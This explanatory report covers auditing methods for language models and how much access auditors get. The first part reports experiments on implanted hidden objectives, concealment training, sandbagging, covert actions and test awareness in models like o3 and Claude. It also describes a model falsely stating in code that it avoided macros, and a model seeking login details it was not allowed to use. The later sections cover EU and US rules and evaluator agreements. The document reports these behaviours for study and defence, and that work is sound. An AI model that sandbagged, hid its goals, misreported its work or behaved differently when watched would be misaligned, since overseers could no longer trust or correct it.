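The strongest evidence that results carry over from one model to another comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. The method implanted beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several OpenAI models. In both Llama and Claude, claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the hardest to implant firmly. These models come from different developers and differ in size, so the pattern is likely to be general.

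Emergent misalignment carried over between models much less reliably. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code, but most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not, and the open models in Domingues and colleagues' comparison ranged from almost no change to a large one. A researcher's prediction for GPT-4o would therefore have depended heavily on which open model they had studied. Subliminal learning also differed between models, appearing reliably in the GPT-4.1 models but inconsistently in a small Qwen model.

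Prompting is the easiest method to compare across open and closed models, and its effects can also differ greatly between them. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely followed a false sentence once the prompt told them to rely on their own knowledge, while the open models DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick still did so more than half the time. The open models were also older, so the gap may reflect their age or training more than their openness. Still, a researcher who tested only the open models would have badly underestimated the instruction's effect on the closed ones.

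Weight edits depend on details of a model's design, which is probably why AlphaEdit worked well in Llama 3 8B but poorly in Gemma 2 2B. Outsiders often don't know these details for a closed model, so they can't reliably predict how well an edit would work.

The evidence on steering closed models comes from their developers. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet using a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and OpenAI found persona features in GPT-4o. Outside researchers have since found similar features in four open models, which makes OpenAI's account more credible. Li and colleagues dispute that account, but they could compare internal directions only in models whose activations they could read. Their explanation could be right for those models and OpenAI's for GPT-4o, and outside researchers can't run the test on GPT-4o that would settle the question.

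A result carries more weight if it holds in several families of open models and correctly predicts the behavior of at least one closed model. Researchers can often test the closed model with prompts alone. For example, they can find an association in an open model's activations, then check whether a closed chatbot makes the decisions they would expect from that association. Predictions about training are harder to check, and for OpenAI's models they will become harder still on 6 January.

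## What deeper access has let auditors find, 2024 to 2026

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors limited to prompts miss a great deal that editing, steering and fine-tuning can reveal. Since then, researchers have tested parts of this argument on models with implanted flaws, and developers have tried some of the methods on their own products.

### The case against black-box audits

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so Casper and colleagues argue that questioning a model can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Auditors have to guess which questions matter, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because the explanations often don't match how it reached those answers.

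They claim several advantages for white-box access:

- Attacks: gradients show an auditor how to change an input so that the model fails, which is faster than trial and error.
- Interpretability: activations can show what a model knows, including things it doesn't mention.
- Fine-tuning: a little further training can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

One of their examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect cases in which the model doesn't. The evidence would be stronger if a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative. But that is hard to establish because, as with LEACE, a non-linear classifier may succeed where every linear one fails.

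Outsiders already have part of the advantage that deeper access gives in attacking models. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open model and then transferred. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, restated the case for deeper access and compared black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, but they ran no experiments either. The experiments since 2025 bear mainly on the claims about interpretability and fine-tuning, and on the premise that questioning a model alone can mislead auditors.

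### The hidden-objective game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues set up what they called an auditing game. They used synthetic documents to give a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. They also trained the model not to reveal the objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

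The game showed that people can uncover a model's hidden objective. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of their tools from that of their skill, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Later researchers therefore used AI agents as players. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent tools to chat with the model, analyse data and inspect the model's internals. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

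A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), pairs a model that describes an activation in words with one that tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an auditing game that also used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the website Noqta, agents with NLAs found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% for the baselines. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* adds that these agents can succeed without access to the model's training data. Access to the internals clearly helped here, although the agents still usually failed.

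### AuditBench

Tests on a single model with a single hidden objective can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and expressing scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up.

The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, using either 40,000 synthetic documents that described it or 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method only taught the models to give answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the stricter one also penalised confessions.

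The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

Three of the tools change how the auditor prompts the model. The auditor can write the beginning of the model's answer (prefilling), have the model continue raw text outside the chat format, or have it write the user's next message. Each tool also came in an assisted version, in which another model generated many varied prompts.

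| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text, assisted | 58.0% |
| User's next message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that used the model's internals beat ordinary chat mainly on models trained with synthetic documents and the milder concealment method. On those models, the five internal tools averaged 46.9% and chat averaged 40.2%. On models with the stricter concealment training, the internal tools averaged nearly four percentage points below chat. On the hardest targets, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stricter training, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

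The averages hide large differences between behaviours. In one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding sparse autoencoder features raised this to 8, because features about AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy. A tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14, but assisted prefilling and assisted raw text both reached 15.

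Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped find this. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had implanted it.

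Some of the failures came from the agent, not the tools. In one case, the features clearly pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model cheated on coding tests. Steering towards honesty also made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A more capable agent might find more with the same tools.

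Assisted raw text gave the best black-box result, succeeding in more than 80% of runs on models trained with synthetic documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest targets. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write similar documents when it continues raw text, so the tool may be recovering the training data. That would not help auditors find a behaviour the model learned in some other way.

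### When the model knows the user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box methods did best. In one experiment, they trained Gemma 2 9B to answer questions about subjects such as health as if the user were always a woman, or always a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. Another model hid an encoded instruction, and a third hid a secret word. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret.

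Prefilling the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" let auditors guess correctly more than 90% of the time for gender and for the encoded instruction. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked about as well. Tools that translated middle-layer activations into words or features also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations then. One tool sometimes returned words for both genders.

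The internal tools looked better in an earlier draft of their study. The secret-word model's training data had contained no unrelated conversations, which biased its activations towards the secret. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, and all the methods became largely ineffective when the model was asked directly for its word.

An ordinary customer may not be able to do the same on a closed model. Cywiński and colleagues call a method black-box if it uses only text, but they note that some of their black-box methods need unusual controls, such as the ability to have the model finish a half-written user message. An auditor who doesn't see any activations may therefore still need more access than a chat window provides.

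### What a single training example revealed

The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities in tests. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a trigger. Unlike the game run by Marks and colleagues, this one included models that did not sandbag, so the auditors could also raise false alarms.

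The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect activations. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Sandbagging? | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
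| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Before the auditors could train the models, they were confident that only Cedar was fit for release. Cedar was imitating a weaker model so closely that its mistakes looked genuine. Training it on a single correct answer then raised its scores sharply, which revealed the imitation.

The auditors still judged only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the task where it was sandbagging. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have corrected both verdicts. Training on one correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. Training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it occurred.

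Linear probes for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, although their predictions would have been somewhat better if they had.

### Do implanted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers planted the flaws in all these experiments. This gives them a known answer to check an auditor's guess against, but the task may differ from a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so an implanted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged during long, varied training. Cywiński and colleagues likewise expect secrets that arise naturally to be more spread out inside the model.

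Taylor and colleagues' results could overstate or understate how well auditors would handle models that underperform in pursuit of some goal. A model trained to underperform until it sees a trigger may be easier to restore, but it may also be harder to catch, because it never writes out a plan that an auditor could read. The study covered only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of auditors, so it can't establish how often the methods work.

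Internal tools have performed poorly, which is even more discouraging if implanted behaviours are easier to read from activations than natural ones. The main evidence for these tools comes from commercial models that nobody deliberately trained to hide anything.

### Editing o3's reasoning about tests

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure this in o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers who can rewrite this reasoning can see how the change affects what the model does next.

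Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that editing passages in which o3 considered whether it was being tested changed how often it took covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information. Removing such passages raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two experiments started from different rates, so each result is best compared only with its own starting rate.

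Reading the reasoning would show whether o3 behaved better in runs where it suspected a test, but those runs might differ in other ways. Editing the reasoning gives better evidence that the suspicion itself affects behaviour. Some doubt remains, because the model didn't write the edited text, and the edit may change more than whether the model suspects a test. Apollo Research also carries out evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in wider access.

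### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

A model can also represent internally that it is being tested without writing this down, which leaves no text to edit. Anthropic addressed this in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports its safety tests of the model. The researchers built steering vectors from pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one describing an ordinary conversation. They suppressed each vector at every layer while the model ran. For comparison, they did the same with vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

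Of the four test-awareness vectors, only the one contrasting testing with conversation had a clear effect. Suppressing it made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with misuse and harmful system prompts. Scores for flattery and for deceiving users when instructed to stayed close to zero, as did rates of blackmail and sabotage.

Anthropic offers two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. The model may assist real misuse more readily than the tests suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises a misuse attempt, in which case it would be equally suspicious of a real one.

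The researchers also used another model to interpret Opus 4.6's activations in the blackmail scenario, and found signs of unspoken test awareness in most runs without steering. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common. The low blackmail rate may therefore be partly due to the model still recognising a test.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in the model's April 2026 system card. Suppressing any of three new vectors again moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10.

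### How far to trust the readings

In automated safety tests of Mythos Preview, the researchers found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, most of which didn't mention a test. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding work inside the company, they found such signs in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. This contrast suggests that the readings respond to something real, although coding work differs from safety tests in many other ways.

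In one case from training, the model was told not to use macros, used them anyway, and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. It never wrote about being graded, but when the researchers translated its activations into words, the resulting text described the line as a signal to possible checkers. An auditor who read only the program could have spotted the false statement, but not the apparent reason for it. The researchers didn't test whether this hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

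Different tools can also disagree. A linear probe for test awareness correlated only weakly with the verbal descriptions. In another case, in which the model deleted a test file, the descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no grader feature. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. Nobody implanted these thoughts, so there is no known correct answer to check the tools against.

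The effects of steering can also be hard to interpret. Suppressing a feature for unsafe code made Mythos Preview stop searching for login details that it wasn't supposed to use. Strengthening the same feature also reduced this searching, because the model then treated the action as unsafe and refused. An auditor who had only suppressed or only strengthened the feature could easily have misunderstood what it does.

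### Why outsiders can't repeat these tests

An ordinary service doesn't provide the controls these experiments need. To repeat them, an outsider would have to rewrite o3's reasoning and have the model continue from the new version, and record Claude's activations for the paired prompts and change them at every layer.

Apollo Research proposes that developers offer "steerable endpoints". The developer would run its model with test awareness suppressed and let outside evaluators question that version, so the evaluators would not need access to the weights or activations. But they would depend on the developer's choice of vector. An evaluator testing Opus 4.6 with one of the three weaker vectors would have seen little or no change in behaviour, and might have concluded that test awareness hardly mattered.

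## What the law and the developers grant auditors, 2025 to December 2026

No law in the EU, California or New York gives private auditors a right to fine-tune a closed model, steer it or read its activations. Their access depends mostly on their contracts with the developer. The closest thing to a general rule is a voluntary EU code.

### The EU code and the Commission's own powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning serious, large-scale harms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet this requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

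Under Appendix 3.4 of the code's safety chapter, developers should give evaluation teams enough access to do the work properly. This can include activations, gradients, raw scores for each token, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers should also give the teams information about the model and enough time, for example 20 business days for most evaluations. But they have to provide activations and gradients only "as appropriate", a term the code doesn't define.

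Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to outsiders. Developers who sign the code must have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and good information security, and must protect confidential information.

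The list of access in Appendix 3.4 doesn't include fine-tuning, but Appendix 3.2, which external evaluations must also meet, names it among the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. An evaluator could therefore argue for fine-tuning access, and a developer could reply that prompting was enough for the risk in question. The code doesn't mention steering, though an evaluator with access to activations would have part of what steering requires.

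A researcher who studies gender associations has a weaker claim because bias against women is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. Those risks are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Commission has stronger powers of its own, enforceable since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model if it can't tell from the developer's documents whether the developer complies with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording might cover activations or fine-tuning, but it mentions neither. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and auditors benefit from these powers only if they are appointed.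 A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What California and New York leave out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

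New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Neither state gives auditors a right to enter a developer's premises or use its models, let alone fine-tune or steer them.

### Three levels of access, and a request for more

The EU code does not define "appropriate" access, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access that evaluators and developers could refer to. Each level combines access to the model with information about it. The last column follows from their classification of fine-tuning, described earlier.

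| Level | Access to the model | Information | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | None |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | On the auditor's own data |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Also with the auditor's own training formula |

AL3 should also allow steering, since white-box access covers all activations. The levels are less useful when a developer grants much more of one kind of access than the other. For instance, an auditor who could read thousands of internal documents but only send the model prompts would have AL3 information and AL1 access to the model.

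In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that promotes the auditing of frontier AI, asked for fine-tuning access and the steerable endpoints described earlier. They also asked for parity, meaning that external evaluators should be able to do what the developer's internal evaluators can. Parity avoids having to agree on a list of tools that might soon be out of date, but outsiders can check for parity only if they know what the internal teams use.

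### Common practice until the summer of 2026

Until recently, external evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). This left them little time to try unfamiliar methods and no access to earlier versions that the developer was already using internally.

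OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving selected organisations more access, including early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the models' written reasoning. None of this let them change the models. To test whether someone could make its open-weight model gpt-oss dangerous by fine-tuning it, OpenAI did the training itself and asked outside assessors to review the method and results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments.

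OpenAI justified this arrangement by pointing out that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for such experiments. That is a fair argument for large-scale training meant to find the worst case, but a much weaker one for small checks, such as the training on a single correct answer that exposed a sandbagging model in Taylor and colleagues' game.

OpenAI also had to approve its assessors' publications. According to excerpts from its contracts, anything an assessor produced by using an unreleased model was confidential, so the assessor needed OpenAI's written permission to publish findings about that model.

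Anthropic gave reviewers internal evidence. In October 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions, received further written and spoken evidence, and judged the redactions justified on balance. A year later, METR reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report under similar terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

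Access became more direct after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had more than a thousand records of the agents' runs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from exclusions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

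### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment.

The pledges of "employee-like" access didn't settle whether evaluators could fine-tune or steer a model. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic can steer Claude, but an employee in sales presumably can't.

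Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Four days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one principle, OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

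In negotiations over publication, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial restrictions in early October, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by Radar Digital. Anthropic replied that its established evaluators controlled their own conclusions and publications, but acknowledged that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said that it removed only confidential information.

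### What Anthropic has put in place

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic also named Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

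*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to take much of METR's argument on trust.

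Employee-like access could include fine-tuning and steering, since Anthropic's own researchers do both. The phrase alone doesn't establish whether METR's team may do so.

### OpenAI's pilot with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose three nonprofit or public-interest evaluators and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting the internals of AI models. Their assignments differ considerably. The table follows the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and for Transluce it follows Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

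| Assessor | Subject | Access to models and records |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
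| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Someone who can only send it prompts and collect its answers has no more control over it than a customer has over a finished chatbot.

Apollo Research has the largest announced assignment. Six of its staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but it cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable.

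As a further condition, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's assignment lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and it has committed to publicly report what it requested and received. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

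OpenAI's terms let METR's assessors set their own priorities within the selected training run and design their own searches and experiments. There is preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use its results to improve safety. Mowshowitz therefore compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

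None of the access described here explicitly includes fine-tuning or steering. Goodfire's analysis of model internals must involve reading activations, but it need not involve changing them. METR's experiments are meant to draw out hidden behaviour, which could involve training. OpenAI promised Apollo "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", and Transluce can use some of its own tools on the models. Any of these descriptions could cover changes to a model, but an assessor who was refused fine-tuning couldn't point to a published promise of it.

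The gap matters most for Apollo's second question. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Steering the model against test awareness, as Anthropic did with Claude, is one of the few ways to check whether it does.

### Does the pilot meet the pledge?

Transluce, one of the assessors, describes its access as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. He thinks the pilot plausibly meets the accord but clearly falls short of the promise.

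In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. This could discourage employees from reporting problems that management would rather not discuss.

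OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI is right about the standards, and a limited pilot is a reasonable way to find out what works. But Altman made the promise without waiting for standards, and reading internal messages requires no new technology.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) and *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) both report the remark. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

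Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also expressed disappointment at what OpenAI saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. The two accounts could both be true, since Chen was describing only "initial" access. OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one model's training and widen the scope later, while Apollo may have understood the offer as final.

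Nightingale's researchers agreed with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, they concluded that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Based on the published description, this conclusion seems right if the narrow scope stands, because evidence from one stage of one model's training can't establish that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. The talks were still under way on 5 December, so the final scope may be wider.

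According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight partly on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models. That argument depends on whether voluntary audits can find problems, so OpenAI has its own reasons to widen auditors' access.

### Secrets, misuse and staff time

The companies are cautious mainly because they want to keep some information secret. Anthropic points out that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training have commercial value. Attackers can also target auditors. METR reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

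Working on site reduces this risk because the weights and records can stay on the developer's machines. Transluce's staff, for example, will use devices and workspace that OpenAI provides. Assessors can still remember how a rival trains its models, so OpenAI's programme includes cooling-off periods, and Radar Digital reports proposals to have employees accompany assessors and to ban assessors from working at competing laboratories at the same time.

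Such rules have drawbacks, partly because few people have the skills to do this work. METR assesses both OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban that applied to individuals would require it to keep separate teams, which is easier for a large organisation than a small one. A ban on whole organisations would also prevent anyone from comparing the two companies using internal access to both.

Misuse is a stronger objection to public fine-tuning than to fine-tuning by auditors. A customer who removes a model's safeguards can keep using the modified model, whereas an auditor working on OpenAI's premises would leave it behind, and OpenAI could delete it. The developer could also run the training itself on examples the auditor submits, then let the auditor question the resulting model. This resembles the public fine-tuning services, but with fewer users and no filters on the data.

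A controlled interface restricts what an auditor can discover. With a steerable endpoint, the auditor depends on the developer's choice of vectors. The developer would also see which examples or concepts the auditor picked, and could train later models to pass the same checks. Letting auditors build their own vectors and keep some tests confidential would address part of the problem, and would require access to activations but not a copy of the weights.

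The burden on staff is harder to judge because developers haven't published how much staff time these arrangements take. Interviews and document requests take researchers' time on every audit, while a steering or training interface takes work to build but could then be used by several assessors. Interviews, the part of an audit that critics most want to expand, may therefore take the most staff time.

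### Who pays, and who can object

Deep access can make an auditor depend on the company that grants it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations and acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors and stated that no payment depended on the results.

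Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR has other sources of money and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. Money is only part of the problem, because OpenAI also approves the Transluce employees who take part, decides on requests for access and can end up deciding whether there is a second assessment. An unpaid assessor that wants to return therefore still has a reason to avoid offending the company.

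The right to describe their own restrictions helps auditors only partly, because disclosure doesn't supply the missing evidence. Transluce can report a refused request, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its argument. If OpenAI refused to allow fine-tuning, readers could learn that the audit was done without it and give less weight to a reassuring result.

### Researchers without a contract

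These arrangements are all limited to selected organisations. A university group, journalist or civil-society organisation without a contract can still use only the public service, and the EU code offers little to those without the required expertise and information security. Transluce warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight, and it supports wider access for other researchers.

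The selection also determines which associations are examined. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they may show whether a model hides its reasoning or works against its developers. None of the four is assigned to study how the model links gender with occupations, or social class with legal aid decisions. A sociologist who wants to know whether ChatGPT treats nurses and surgeons differently can question it as a customer, but can't look at its activations or ask one of the embedded teams to do so.
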